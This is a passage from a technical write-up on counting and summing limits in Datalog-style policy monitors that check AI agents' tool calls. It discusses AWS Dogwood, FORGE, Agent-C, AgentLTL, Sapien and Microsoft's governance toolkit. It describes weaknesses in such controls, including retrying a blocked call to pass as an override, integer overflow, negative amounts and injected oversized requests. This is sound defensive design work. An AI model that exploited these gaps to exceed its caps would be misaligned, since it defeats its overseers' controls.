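       (transfer::request{ input.amount: x } && tp(t))))
  == total && total > 900
```

The sum ranges over pairs of an amount `x` and a time point `t`. It adds only the amounts, but equal amounts at different time points both count because they belong to different pairs. AWS's rate limit counts only time points, which gives one per matching request as long as no two requests share a time point. Dogwood also has shorter forms such as `sum_within`, which InfoQ describes as macros over the same core logic. Anyone using these forms can check that two $100 transfers add up to $200.

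Two events at different time points (positions in the log) can have the same timestamp if the clock is too coarse to separate them. A timestamp is therefore a poor substitute for a call ID in Datalog. If timestamps are recorded to the minute, two $100 transfers in the same minute would still merge.

Two events can also share a time point. MonPoly's log format treats events on the same line as simultaneous, and on one line of the sample log, Bob and Dan each withdraw $300. The formula groups by user, so it keeps the two withdrawals separate. A Dogwood sum over amounts and time points would add $300 only once if both events fell at one time point, because it doesn't include the user.

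Whether this can happen in Dogwood depends on how the service assigns time points to parallel calls. An example from AWS's announcement, which InfoQ retells, suggests that each request gets its own time point. In it, three $2,000 transfers arrive at the same time under a $5,000 cap, and a rule that sums requests denies the third. If the three had shared a time point, the sum would have been $2,000 and all of them would have passed.

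Other deployments may behave differently from the example, but an author can test for the problem. With total requests capped at $900, the agent sends two $400 transfers in parallel and then one of $200. The last should fail because it would bring the total to $1,000. If it passes, the two equal transfers have probably merged. Including the request ID in the sum would be a more direct safeguard, but although every event has one, AWS doesn't list it among the fields a condition may use.

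### FORGE's limit on unscanned edits

A published Soufflé-style sum appears in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, in a case study of a coding agent in the editor VS Code. The agent can edit files and push code to a shared repository. One set of rules blocks a push until a security scanner has checked every edit. An agent could still make many large edits and scan only at the end, when faults are harder to trace and fix, so a further rule blocks new edits once the unscanned changes exceed 1,000 lines. With shorter names, it reads:

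```
covered(e) :- edit(e), passed_scan(s), depends(s, e).

unscanned(e, n) :- edit_size(e, n), !covered(e).

unscanned_total(t) :- t = sum n : { unscanned(_, n) }.

overdue() :- unscanned_total(t), t > 1000.

deny(a) :- is_edit(a), overdue().
```

The first rule marks an edit as covered if a passing scan depends on it, so a scan that the agent ran before the edit doesn't count. The next rule uses `!` ("not") to collect the sizes of the edits that no passing scan covers. The program is stratified, as Soufflé requires, because none of the sum's inputs depend on the total.

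Suppose the agent has made edits of 600, 350 and 350 lines without a scan. The total is 1,300, so the rule blocks the next edit. An engine that removed repeated sizes would get 950 and allow it. After a passing scan that covers all three edits, the total falls below the threshold and the agent can continue. If there are no unscanned edits, `overdue` doesn't hold, whether the empty sum is 0 or has no value.

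The sum leaves out the proposed edit. With 950 unscanned lines already recorded, the agent can add 5,000 more in a single edit, and the rule only takes effect on the next one. This is tolerable for a rule meant to prompt earlier scans, since a separate rule on pushes still keeps unscanned code out of the repository, but it would not be acceptable in a spending cap. The paper describes the 1,000-line threshold as a heuristic for demonstrations, which larger projects would need to adjust.

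The published rules have a more serious problem when a scan fails. Only a passing scan covers an edit, so if the unscanned total is above 1,000 and the scanner finds a fault, the total doesn't fall and the rule blocks the edit that would fix the fault. An allow rule can't override that denial. One solution is to let any completed scan, passed or failed, reset the total for this rule, while the rule on pushes still requires a pass.

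### Number types and currency units

A correct rule can still fail if the total is too large for its number type. Scallop uses 32-bit signed integers unless the author chooses another type, and a sum has the same type as the values it adds. Soufflé's `number` is also 32 bits wide by default. The largest 32-bit signed integer is 2,147,483,647, which in cents is about $21.5 million. If the arithmetic wraps around, as it does in many programming languages, a total just above that limit becomes a large negative number and no longer exceeds the cap.

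Dogwood's `Long` has 64 bits, which is plenty for dollars and cents but not enough for every currency. Programs often store amounts of the cryptocurrency ether in wei. One ether is 10¹⁸ wei, so a 64-bit total overflows at about 9.2 ether. Scallop's 128-bit integers are large enough for such totals.

Two short rules keep the total of completed transfers plus the proposed one within a safe range:

```
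deny(c) :- proposed(c), amount(c, a), a <= 0.
deny(c) :- proposed(c), amount(c, a), a > 900.
```

With a $900 cap, completed transfers can't exceed $900, and the second rule limits the proposed amount to $900 too. Any total above $1,800 therefore comes from a call that the monitor denies anyway. The monitor must also reject any amount too large to store as a fact. The first rule blocks negative amounts. The agent writes the amount, and if the transfer tool accepted −$500, that call would lower the total and allow more spending.

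Storing amounts in whole cents is safer than storing them as decimal fractions of a dollar. Scallop's sales example uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216. If a program keeps a total in cents in that format, adding one cent to $167,772.16 leaves it unchanged. The cap must use the same unit as the amounts. AWS's sample transfer tool takes the amount as an integer, and that type doesn't show whether 900 means $900 or $9.

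A count in Scallop is an unsigned integer, and the language doesn't allow a direct comparison with a signed one. An author who stores the limit as a signed integer has to convert either the count or the limit first.

If an agent pays in several currencies, a plain sum would add 100 dollars to 100 yen. The author can make the currency a grouping key and give each currency its own cap. In the rules below, `counted_in` is `counted` with a column for the currency:

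```
deny(c) :- proposed(c), currency(c, k), cap(k, limit),
           total = sum x : { counted_in(_, k, x) },
           total > limit.
deny(c) :- proposed(c), currency(c, k), !cap(k, _).
```

The second rule denies payments in any currency without a cap. Without this rule, those payments would be unlimited, because the first rule would have no limit to compare them with. As with caps per payee, an agent can spend up to the cap in each currency, so a single overall limit requires the monitor to convert each amount to a common currency before summing. The monitor should store the converted amount with the call, because recalculating the total at each day's exchange rate could push it over the cap without any new payment.

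## Setting numeric limits in languages that cannot count

Plain Datalog has no count or sum, and some of the languages researchers have designed for agents' tool calls lack them too. A rule author can still set a limit by listing enough separate events in one rule, carrying a running number from each event to the next, or leaving the counting to the program that runs the rules.

### Listing N + 1 different events

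An agent has gone over a limit of two deletions if the trace contains three different ones, and a rule can look for those without counting:

```
deny(c) :- proposed(c), request(c, "delete", _),
           request(a, "delete", _), request(b, "delete", _),
           a != b, a != c, b != c.
```

At minute 63, `c` is d3, and `a` and `b` match d1 and d2, so the rule denies the call. At minute 59, the trace contains only two deletions, so the rule derives nothing. Without the inequalities, all three variables could match the same call, and the rule would deny the first deletion. To limit distinct files instead, the rule's author would compare files rather than call IDs, and d3 would pass. The rule is monotone, so it needs no special conditions when combined with recursion.

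The rule grows quickly with the limit. A limit of N requires N + 1 events and N(N + 1)/2 inequalities, so a limit of 10 requires 55 inequalities and a limit of 100 requires 5,050. Changing the limit also means rewriting the rule, so the number can't come from a fact that an administrator edits.

Matching can also be slow. To enforce a limit of three deletions, the rule looks for four, and a trace with 1,000 deletions contains 41,417,124,750 sets of four in time order. A rule that uses only inequalities matches each set in all 24 orders. Even if one of the four must be the proposed call, there are 165,668,499 ways to pick three earlier ones. Listing every match would take far too long for a check before each tool call. But a denial needs only one match, so an engine can stop at the first. It then finishes almost at once when the run is over its limit, and when the run is within the limit,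 there are at most three deletions to try.

This method is impractical for most sums. One transfer of $901 breaks a $900 cap, and so do 901 transfers of $1. Even in a language that can add the amounts, a rule writer would need 901 rules for whole-dollar amounts, one for each possible number of transfers, and 90,001 rules for amounts in cents.

### The same method in temporal logic and regular expressions

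Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of events with operators such as F, "at this event or a later one", and X, "at the next event". If `delete` is true at every delete request, the following formula holds for runs with at least three:

```
F (delete & X F (delete & X F delete))
```

Each X moves past the deletion just matched, so the next F must match a different one. Negating this formula gives the limit of two. A limit of 100 would need 101 nested copies of F.

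In a regular expression, let `d` stand for a deletion and `o` for any other call. This pattern matches runs with at most two deletions:

```
o* (d o*)? (d o*)?
```

The star means "any number, including none", and the question mark makes a group optional. A limit of 100 requires writing the group 100 times. Many regular-expression tools accept the shorthand `(d o*){0,100}`, but a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states) that checks the pattern still needs a separate state for each count from 0 to 100.

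Neither notation can add up amounts in general, because a symbol such as `d` carries no number. An author could define a separate symbol for every possible amount. An automaton with one state for each total from $0 to $900, and one more for anything higher, could then enforce a $900 cap in whole dollars. The written formula would have to cover every way transfers can add up to the cap. Some limits are impossible even with these symbols. Enforcing a rule that payments out must never exceed payments in requires tracking a difference of any size, which a fixed number of states can't do.

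### Carrying a running number along the trace

Recursion offers a shorter program that works for any limit. It gives the first deletion the number 1 and each later deletion a number one higher than the deletion before it:

```
running(e, 1)     :- first(e).
running(f, n + 1) :- running(e, n), next(e, f).

deny(c) :- proposed(c), running(c, n), n > 2.
```

At minute 63, the facts are `first("d1")`, `next("d1", "d2")`, `next("d2", "d3")` and `proposed("d3")`. The rules then run as follows.

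| Round | New fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `running("d1", 1)` | first rule |
| 2 | `running("d2", 2)` | second rule, from d1 |
| 3 | `running("d3", 3)` | second rule, from d2 |
| 4 | `deny("d3")` | third rule |
| 5 | none | |

The same approach can handle sums if the rules use each transfer's amount instead of 1. It gives the same total as Soufflé's `sum` when applied to the completed transfers and the proposed one.

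The program needs to know which deletion comes next. The simplest way is for the monitor to write a `next` fact whenever it records a deletion. Datalog can also work it out from the times, using negation. Here `del` holds each deletion and its time:

```
between(e, f) :- del(e, t), del(_, u), del(f, v), t < u, u < v.
next(e, f)    :- del(e, t), del(f, v), t < v, !between(e, f).
```

With 1,000 deletions, the first of these rules must check 166,167,000 sets of three. It can also go wrong when times are equal. If d2 and d3 had happened in the same minute, both would have followed d1 directly and received the number 2, and the monitor would have denied neither. Ordering events by their position in the trace is safer than ordering them by timestamp.

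The addition also removes Datalog's guarantee that every program stops, because `n + 1` creates values that weren't in the facts. This program stops for a different reason. The links in `next` only lead forward in time, so a finite trace gives a finite chain. But if a bug added `next("d3", "d1")`, the rules would go on to derive `running("d1", 4)`, `running("d2", 5)` and so on without end. An author can restore the guarantee by replacing the addition with a short table of facts:

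```
plus_one(1, 2).
plus_one(2, 3).
plus_one(3, 3).

running(f, m) :- running(e, n), next(e, f), plus_one(n, m).
```

The only possible numbers are now 1, 2 and 3, where 3 means "three or more", so the rules always reach a fixpoint, whatever `next` contains. The last `plus_one` fact is easy to forget, but without it a fourth deletion would get no number and the monitor would let it through.

### Keeping the counter in the host program

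The host program is the code that runs the rule engine, such as the monitor. It can keep the count in an ordinary variable and pass the current value to the rules as a fact:

```
deletions_so_far(2).

deny(c) :- proposed(c), request(c, "delete", _),
           deletions_so_far(n), n >= 2.
```

The rule uses `>=` because the count leaves out the proposed call. This method works in almost any policy language, since the rule only compares two numbers. It handles sums as easily as counts, and the check takes no longer at the end of a run than at the start.

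When the host keeps the count, the rule no longer defines what it limits. `deletions_so_far` might or might not include failed attempts, and it might cover one session or a whole day. A reviewer has to check the host's code to find out. The counter can also differ from the trace. If the host keeps it only in memory, it returns to zero when the process restarts, even though the agent has already deleted the files. The host must also remove old values, because a leftover `deletions_so_far(2)` would keep blocking deletions after a reset.

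### What Agent-C, AgentLTL and Sapien can count

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call against rules while the model is still generating it. The full grammar of its language has five predicates. `Exists` and `Forall` test calls one at a time, while `Before`, `After` and `Seq` each relate two calls. The grammar allows addition and multiplication only of values that a formula names, so the language cannot count or sum over the trace.

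A rule can still set a limit of one. The retail policy in the paper's tests lets the agent call the tools for exchanging or modifying an order only once, and a rule can enforce this by forbidding any sequence of two such calls. This method doesn't extend to a limit of two, because each predicate is matched to events independently. If a formula includes "a deletion followed by another deletion" twice, the same pair of deletions satisfies both parts. Each of the five predicates has the same truth value on a trace of two identical deletions as on a trace of three, so no combination of them can distinguish the two traces.

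Higher limits in Agent-C therefore need a counter outside the rules. The `state()` construct can read one through a function that the tool's developer supplies. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes such values during the run. They report that agents under Agent-C complied with their policies in 100% of tests, but this result provides little evidence about spending caps, because the test policies contain no running total. Their limits, such as "at most three gift cards", apply to a single booking.

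*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adds a basic test to LTL that counts calls. `CalledN(delete, 2, ≤)` holds if the trace contains at most two calls to the delete tool, and the formula stays the same length for a limit of 1,000. The test matches only the tool's name, so it can't count deletions of a particular file or transfers above $100. The trace stores each call's position but not its time, so there is no built-in way to write "three per hour".

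AgentLTL has no built-in sum either. It lists resource consumption and timing among the things its set of constraints doesn't cover. The language accepts user-defined predicates, functions that read the whole trace and return true or false. One of these could add up transfers, and it would be safer than a stored counter because it recalculates the total from the trace. But the formula would show only the function's name, so a reviewer would still have to read the code.

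AgentLTL can enforce an upper limit such as "at most two deletions" during a run, because no later call can repair the violation once a third deletion happens. It can check a lower limit such as "at least two deletions" only when the run ends. In the block-and-warn mode, AgentLTL blocks a call that breaks a rule, but if the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, it treats the repeat as a deliberate override and lets it run. An agent could therefore exceed a deletion limit by trying again, so a hard cap needs one of the stricter modes.

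Sapien, a policy engine from researchers at Google, uses regular expressions. As Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, explain, a language model writes a new policy for each task from the user's prompt and the tools' documentation. The grammar has sequence, choice, unlimited repetition and interleaving, but no shorthand for "up to N times". This policy allows any number of reads and at most two deletions:

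```
read_file* || (delete_file . delete_file)
```

The dot puts the deletions in sequence, and `||` allows the reads anywhere among them. Sapien allows a call if the calls so far could begin a permitted sequence, so the agent may also stop after one deletion or none. A limit of ten needs ten copies of `delete_file`. Each copy has two states in Sapien's automaton, and interleaving multiplies the states of its parts. Ten copies in sequence take 20 states, but ten joined by `||` take 1,024, and twenty take more than a million.

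Sapien can handle sums better than one would expect from its grammar. A policy that repeats a call pattern can collect the completed calls in a list. Conditions on later arguments are Python functions, which can read this list. In one of the paper's examples, the agent reads any number of emails and may then forward only one that it has read. A spending cap could use the same mechanism to add the proposed amount to the earlier ones. The function would have to read the list while the loop was still filling it, so a policy author should test it on the first transfer, when there are no earlier amounts.

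This keeps the limit and the code that calculates the total together in one policy. Each policy covers only one task, so the total does too. A user who gives the agent two tasks, each with a $900 cap, allows $1,800 in all. A language model writes both the Python and the pattern, so the cap may take effect without anyone having read it.

### A limit in the policy, a counter in the application

In Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, a policy can include a limit that the policy engine doesn't enforce. The sample policy in *Chapter 3*, Microsoft's tutorial on rate limiting, contains the line `max_tool_calls: 3`. The tutorial explains that this number is metadata for the application to read, and it includes a Python loop that keeps the count and stops the agent. It also describes a token bucket, which is separate code that limits calls per second.

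This division makes the limit hard to audit, because the policy file is the same whether or not the application contains the loop. Replaying the recorded calls through the policy engine wouldn't help, because the sample policy blocks only database deletion and allows everything else by default. The engine would therefore allow a fourth call whether or not the application had enforced the limit.

An auditor would have to read the loop to learn what the limit covers. The tutorial's loop adds one for each task, not for each tool call, so if every task made five calls, the agent could make fifteen under a limit of three. The tutorial also calls the limit a lifetime cap, while the toolkit's specification, Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine*, defines it as a maximum per request, with a default of 10. With a limit of 10, an agent could make 10 calls over twenty requests under the first definition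 and 200 under the second.

Other parts of the toolkit leave less to the application. One Microsoft sample policy denies a call when the field `tool_call_count` is greater than 50. The policy engine makes the comparison, but other code must supply the count and decide whether it includes the current call. In the toolkit's .NET version, Microsoft shows a rule whose action is a rate limit of 100 calls per minute.

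The toolkit can also add up figures from several agents. Siddique (2026), in *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, gives an example in which three agents report 40, 35 and 30 calls. The engine adds these up to 105, which exceeds a limit of 100 per minute, so it slows the agents down. It relies on each agent's code to report its calls. If the third agent's code failed to do so, the total would be 75 and the engine would take no action.

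Microsoft acknowledges that enforcement for agents is often scattered across prompts, application code and policy engines. It proposes to fix this with the Agent Control Specification, a file that sets out where, when and how a system applies its policies. For a numeric limit, an auditor also needs the numbers behind each decision. An application that keeps its own counter should therefore log the count, the limit and the call's ID every time it allows or denies a call, so that the auditor can recount the calls in the trace and compare. The toolkit links its audit records cryptographically, which Siddique says helps make tampering detectable, but these links can't reveal a call that the application never recorded.

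## Keeping counts separate from recursion

A counter in the host program can't interfere with recursion, because the rules receive a finished number. When the rules do their own counting, the engine has to finish deriving the facts before it counts them. Stratification is the usual way to ensure this.

### Sorting rules into layers

Suppose a policy denies every further call once a run contains more than two tainted events:

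```
tainted(e) :- untrusted(e).
tainted(e) :- depends(e, s), tainted(s).

tainted_total(n) :- n = count : { tainted(_) }.

deny(c) :- proposed(c), tainted_total(n), n > 2.
```

A dependency graph shows whether these rules are safe to combine. Krötzsch (2025), in *Advanced Features of Datalog*, draws an arrow from each relation in a rule's conditions to the relation in its conclusion, and marks the arrows that come from negated conditions. Aggregates need the same mark. With `==>` for a marked arrow, the graph is:

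```
untrusted     --> tainted
depends       --> tainted
tainted       --> tainted
tainted       ==> tainted_total
tainted_total --> deny
proposed      --> deny
```

A program is stratified if no cycle in its graph contains a marked arrow. The only cycle here is the plain arrow from `tainted` to itself, so this program is stratified. FORGE's cap on unscanned edits is stratified too.

The engine can then number the layers. A conclusion's layer must be at least as high as those of its ordinary conditions, and higher than that of any relation its rule negates or aggregates. The recorded facts go in layer 0, `tainted` in layer 1, and `tainted_total` and `deny` in layer 2. The engine runs layer 1 to its fixpoint before it starts layer 2. In the earlier example, layer 1 gives three tainted events: the document, the summary and the email. The engine then counts them and denies the call.

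If the engine instead applied all the rules in every round, it would derive totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn and keep all four. A rule that allowed calls while the total was at most 2 would then apply, although the true total is 3. With layers, the engine can run each aggregate rule exactly once. Several ways of numbering the layers may be valid, but Krötzsch notes that they all give the same result.

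The strict condition covers only the relations that the rule aggregates. In Soufflé these are the relations inside the braces, so a rule can be recursive outside them:

```
reach(b) :- reach(a), delegates(a, b),
            n = count : { delegates(a, _) }, n < 5.
```

This rule follows delegation from agent to agent, but only through agents with fewer than five delegates. It counts recorded `delegates` facts, which the recursion doesn't change. In Nemo, the aggregate goes in the rule's conclusion, and Krötzsch requires every relation in the conditions of such a rule to be in a lower layer. A Nemo author would therefore compute the count in a separate rule first.

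Layers slow down an engine that runs on several machines, because all the machines must finish one layer before any can start the next. Hechavarría Fajardo, Aamer and Ketsman found in *Optimizing Stratified Datalog with Count* that programs with a built-in count never need more layers than equivalent programs with negation alone, and sometimes need fewer.

### Cycles with no result or two

Suppose an author wants to let a single transfer through and writes "allow a call if no call is allowed":

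```
allow(c) :- proposed(c), n = count : { allow(_) }, n = 0.
```

The graph has a marked arrow from `allow` to itself. If t1 is the only proposed call, no answer is consistent. Leaving out `allow("t1")` makes the count 0, so the rule derives `allow("t1")`. Including it makes the count 1, so nothing supports it.

The author might try to repair the rule by leaving the call itself out of the count:

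```
allow(c) :- proposed(c),
            n = count : { allow(d), d != c }, n = 0.
```

This works for one call. If the monitor submits t1 and t2 to the engine together, allowing either one rules out the other. There are then two consistent results, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

If an engine ran this program anyway and applied the rule to both calls at once, it would allow both in one round, neither in the next, and so on forever. If it handled the calls one by one, the verdict would depend on which one it handled first. Krötzsch describes both behaviors for a similar pair of rules with negation.

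The textbook chapter *Recursion and Negation* gives an example with an explicit count, based on the game of life. A dead cell comes alive if at least two of its neighbors are alive and have the same color, and a live cell dies if it has more than three live neighbors. In the example, a dead cell has four live neighbors, two blue and two red. It comes alive, dies because it has four live neighbors, and comes alive again, endlessly.

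The chapter also describes an "inflationary" way of running rules, in which the engine never removes a fact it has derived. This always terminates, but it would not enforce the one-transfer limit, because the engine would allow both t1 and t2 in the first round and never withdraw either.

Soufflé, Nemo and RDFox avoid these problems by requiring stratified aggregates. They check only the shape of a program's dependency graph, so they also reject some cycles that are harmless because the aggregate is monotone.

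### Recursing first and summing afterwards

Many programs that seem to need a recursive sum need only recursion followed by an ordinary sum. Suppose a planner delegates work to two workers, each of which spends $10. Both workers use the same sub-agent, which spends $40. The planner spends nothing itself, so the whole job costs $60.

An obvious way to compute the total is to add each agent's own spending to the totals of the agents directly below it:

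```
total(a, x + below) :- spent(a, x),
    below = sum y : { delegates(a, b), total(b, y) }.
```

If an empty sum is 0, the sub-agent's total is $40 and each worker's is $50, so the planner's is $100, which counts the sub-agent's $40 twice, once through each worker. Soufflé would reject this rule because `total` depends on a sum of `total`. A recursive function in the host program would return $100 without raising an error.

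The safe version first finds all the agents below each agent, then collects their calls, and adds up the amounts last:

```
under(a, a) :- agent(a).
under(a, b) :- delegates(a, m), under(m, b).

spend(a, c, x) :- under(a, b), cost(b, c, x).

total(a, s) :- agent(a), s = sum x : { spend(a, _, x) }.
```

The engine finds the sub-agent below the planner by two routes but stores `under("planner", "sub")` only once, so the sub-agent's call appears once among the planner's calls.

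| Agent | Own spending | Total, including agents below |
|---|---|---|
| sub-agent | $40 | $40 |
| worker 1 | $10 | $50 |
| worker 2 | $10 | $50 |
| planner | $0 | $60 |

The call ID `c` also matters here. If `spend` held only the agent and the amount, the workers' two $10 calls would merge into one and the planner's total would be $50.

Each worker's total includes the full $40, which may be unfair if only one of them asked for the expensive work. The delegation graph doesn't show which worker each of the sub-agent's calls was for, so the monitor has to record this to charge each worker for its own requests.

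The error in the recursive sum can grow quickly. Suppose ten such pairs of workers were stacked, with both workers in each pair delegating to the same agent, which delegates to the next pair. There would be 1,024 routes from top to bottom, so a single $40 call at the bottom would add $40,960 to the planner's total. If the sub-agent also delegated back to worker 1, that worker's total would have to equal $50 plus itself, which is impossible. The safe version still works, because `under` can hold at most one fact for each pair of agents.

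*Scaling-Up In-Memory Datalog Processing* (2018) uses the same order for a general graph problem. Its program first computes which vertices each vertex can reach, and then an added rule counts them for each vertex. Such programs need recursion. *Low-complexity aggregation in GraphLog and Datalog* shows that rules with aggregates but no recursion cannot compute reachability, given a standard assumption in complexity theory.

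The arithmetic should stay in the upper layer where possible. Krötzsch gives the example of finding the shortest path by first deriving the length of every path and then taking the minimum. This program is stratified, but if the graph has a cycle, there are infinitely many paths of ever greater length, so the lower layer never finishes and the engine never computes the minimum.

### What stratified aggregates can express

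In *How Expressive Is Stratified Aggregation?*, Mumick and Shmueli (1995) proved that Datalog with aggregates in layers but no arithmetic cannot count the paths between each pair of nodes in a graph, even if the graph has no cycles. The recursive sum in the delegation example is similar to counting paths, since it charges the planner once for every path to the sub-agent.

The example of the stacked workers suggests why a fixed program can't express the query. Each pair doubles the number of paths, so the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of agents. A fixed program has a fixed number of layers, and a count in any layer can't exceed the number of facts that the layer below can hold, which grows only polynomially.

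Integer addition removes this restriction. Mumick and Shmueli proved that Datalog with stratified aggregates and integer addition can express every computable query over ordered data. As a result, no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it will stop.

They also compared aggregates with negation. *Network-wide Configuration Synthesis* (2016) cites their result that Datalog with stratified negation is as expressive as Datalog with stratified aggregates. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) adds the condition that the language must have built-in relations, such as those for arithmetic.

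*The Deductive Database System LDL++* shows how negation can replace a count. Its program arranges the elements of a set in a chain, much like the `next` facts for deletions, and numbers them in order. The number given to the last element, the one with no successor, is the count. Because "no successor" is a negated condition, a count needs the same layering as negation. The method also needs the elements to have an order, without which stratified negation can't even determine whether a set has an odd number of elements. A monitor can use the order of the calls in a trace.

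Even so, some queries with a definite answer don't fit into layers. According to a review of *The expressive power of stratified logic programs*, stratified programs can express less than fixpoint logic, a more general language with recursion. Researchers believed otherwise for a time, but the published proof was wrong.

### A limit that counts only permitted calls

A common spending limit also breaks the layering, although it has a clear meaning. It allows a transfer if its amount, together with the transfers allowed before it, is at most the cap. For a $600 cap, the rule would be:

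```
allowed(c) :- transfer(c, a, i), !blocked(c),
              before = sum x : { allowed(d), transfer(d, x, j),
                                 j < i },
              before + a <= 600.
```

Here `i` and `j` are positions in the trace, `blocked` holds the calls that another rule denies, and an empty sum is again 0. The rule derives `allowed` from a sum over `allowed`, so Soufflé rejects it.

On the running trace, the two ways of counting give these results:

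| Call | Amount | Permitted total with this call | Verdict | Attempted total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | $100 | $100 | allow | $100 | allow |
| t2 | $100 | $200 | allow | $200 | allow |
| t3 | $250 | not counted | deny (payee) | $450 | deny (payee) |
| t4 | $300 | $500 | allow | $750 | deny |
| t5 | $300 | $800 | deny | $1,050 | deny |
| t6 | $200 | $700 | deny | $1,250 | deny |

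A rule that totals only permitted calls allows the transfer at minute 58 and denies those at minutes 61 and 62, whereas totaling all attempts, as before, denies all three. The permitted total stays at $500 after both denials, so a later $100 transfer could still go through. If amounts are positive, the permitted total cannot exceed the cap, because the rule checks the total before each addition.

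The condition `!blocked(c)` is easy to omit. Without it, the rule would treat the $250 transfer to the unknown payee as allowed because it fits under the cap. The $300 transfer at minute 58 would then bring the total to $750, and the monitor would deny it.

On this trace, the permitted total gives the same verdicts as a total of completed transfers plus the proposed one. The two totals differ when the monitor has allowed a call that later fails or is still running, because only the permitted total includes that call.

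A cap on attempts has a worse failure than the one in the table. Suppose the agent misplaces a decimal point and first requests $5,000 instead of $50. The monitor refuses and no money moves, but the attempted total is now $5,000, so every later transfer in the run breaks the $600 cap, even one for $1. An attacker who can slip an instruction into a document could do this deliberately to stop an agent from paying anyone. A separate rule against single transfers above $600 wouldn't help, because the refused request would still count toward the attempted total. A permitted total lets the corrected $50 transfer through, so it is usually the better choice for a spending cap.

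### Why the limit still has one meaning

The verdict on each transfer depends only on verdicts at earlier positions in the trace. The verdict on t1 depends on no others, the verdict on t2 depends on the one on t1, and so on. Evaluating them in order therefore gives exactly one result, even though the relation `allowed` depends on itself.

Logicians call such a program locally stratified. Local stratification assigns individual facts to layers, rather than whole relations as ordinary stratification does. Here `allowed("t4")` can go in layer 4 and `allowed("t5")` in layer 5, and each sum uses only facts from lower layers. *Scaling Datalog for Machine Learning on Big Data* (2012) points out that this property depends on the data, so an engine can't always establish it from the rules alone.

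A small mistake in the time condition can bring back the problems of the one-transfer rules. With `j <= i` instead of `j < i`, the total of earlier transfers can also include the current one. A first transfer of $400 then has no consistent verdict. If the rule doesn't allow it, the sum is 0 and the rule has to allow it. If the rule allows it, the sum is already $400, and adding the same $400 again breaks the cap. A $100 transfer would still pass, so a test with small amounts might miss the mistake.

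The data can cause a cycle too. If the monitor logs a retry under the original call's ID, that ID has two positions, and the call is counted among its own previous calls. The verdict on the call then depends on itself. Giving every attempt its own ID and position prevents this. A different problem arises if two transfers share a position. Neither is included in the other's total, so two $400 transfers could both pass under the $600 cap.

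XY-stratification is a test that can confirm the order from the rules alone. It requires each recursive relation to have a column for the step, and each rule to stay within a step or move to the next one. The limit fits this form if a relation called `ledger` carries the permitted transfers forward:

```
ledger(i + 1, c, x) :- ledger(i, c, x), turn(i, _).
ledger(i + 1, c, x) :- allowed(i, c), amount(c, x).

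allowed(i, c) :- turn(i, c), amount(c, a), !blocked(c),
                 before = sum x : { ledger(i, _, x) },
                 before + a <= 600.
```

The fact `turn(4, "t4")` makes t4 the fourth transfer. At step 4, the ledger contains t1 and t2, so the sum is $200 and the rule allows another $300. At step 5, the ledger also contains t4, and the sum is $500.

The test renames the recursive relations in each rule. A relation at the same step as the conclusion gets the prefix `new`, as does the conclusion itself, and a relation at an earlier step gets the prefix `old`. The test then drops the step column. If the resulting program is stratified in the ordinary sense, the original is locally stratified. Here the recursive relations give these arrows:

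```
old_ledger  --> new_ledger
old_allowed --> new_ledger
new_ledger  ==> new_allowed
```

There is no cycle, so the limit passes the test. In the original graph, `ledger` and `allowed` form a cycle with a marked arrow because their names are the same at every step. *Scaling Datalog for Machine Learning on Big Data* uses this test to show that its recursive programs, which also contain aggregates, have a single well-defined result.

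### Storing each verdict as a fact

A monitor doesn't need an engine that recognizes local stratification. It decides one call at a time, so it can write down each verdict and give the earlier ones to the engine as recorded facts:

```
counted(c, x) :- verdict(c, "allow"), request(c, "transfer", _),
                 amount(c, x).
counted(c, x) :- proposed(c), request(c, "transfer", _),
                 amount(c, x).

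deny(c) :- proposed(c), request(c, "transfer", _),
           total = sum x : { counted(_, x) },
           total > 600.
```

No rule derives `verdict`, so the graph has no arrow from `deny` back to `counted`, and Soufflé accepts the program. The monitor adds a new `verdict` fact after each evaluation, so the feedback from decisions to later totals happens outside the rules. At minute 58, t1 and t2 are recorded as allowed, and the total with t4 is $500. The monitor allows t4 and records that, so the total at minute 61 is $800.

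The stored verdict has to be the monitor's final decision, made after it applies all the other rules. If the monitor stored only the result of the spending rule, the $250 transfer to the unknown payee would count again. The monitor also has to store the verdict before it decides the next transfer, or the next total will be too low.

Stored verdicts also make it safer to change a limit during a run. Suppose an administrator lowers the cap from $600 to $400 just after minute 58, when $500 has already left the account. With stored verdicts, the monitor denies both later transfers. A monitor that recalculated every verdict under the new cap would treat the $300 transfer at minute 58 as denied and count only $200 as spent. It would deny the $300 transfer at minute 61 but allow the $200 transfer at minute 62, bringing the agent's actual spending to $700.

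## Using monotone aggregates inside recursion

Stratification makes an engine finish deriving a set of facts before it counts them. Some useful rules can't be evaluated in that order because they use the count to derive more of the facts being counted. These rules can still be safe if the test on the count is monotone, because a monotone test that passes on some of the facts also passes on all of them.

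### Counting before the facts are complete

Suppose a monitor treats a message as suspect if a scanner flagged it, or if it depends on at least two suspect messages:

```
suspect(m) :- flagged(m).
suspect(m) :- message(m),
              n = count : { depends(m, s), suspect(s) },
              n >= 2.
```

The scanner has flagged m1 and m2. Message m3 depends on m1 and m2, m4 depends on m2 and m3, and m5 depends on m4 and m6. The table shows how many suspect sources the engine finds for each message in each round.

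| Round | Sources of m3 | Sources of m4 | Sources of m5 | New suspect messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | m1, m2 (flagged) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | m3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | m4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | none |

In round 2 the count for m4 is too low because the engine hasn't yet derived that m3 is suspect. This does no harm, because the rule derives nothing from the low count and the engine counts again in round 3. Message m5 never becomes suspect because nothing makes m6 suspect.

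The result would be wrong if the test were "exactly two" and m4 also depended on m1. In round 2 the engine would find two suspect sources for m4, m1 and m2, and mark it as suspect. In round 3 it would find three, so m4 would no longer pass the test, but the engine has no step for withdrawing the mark.

Soufflé rejects both versions, because `suspect` depends on a count of `suspect`. For a threshold of two, the author can name two different sources instead:

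```
suspect(m) :- depends(m, a), depends(m, b), a != b,
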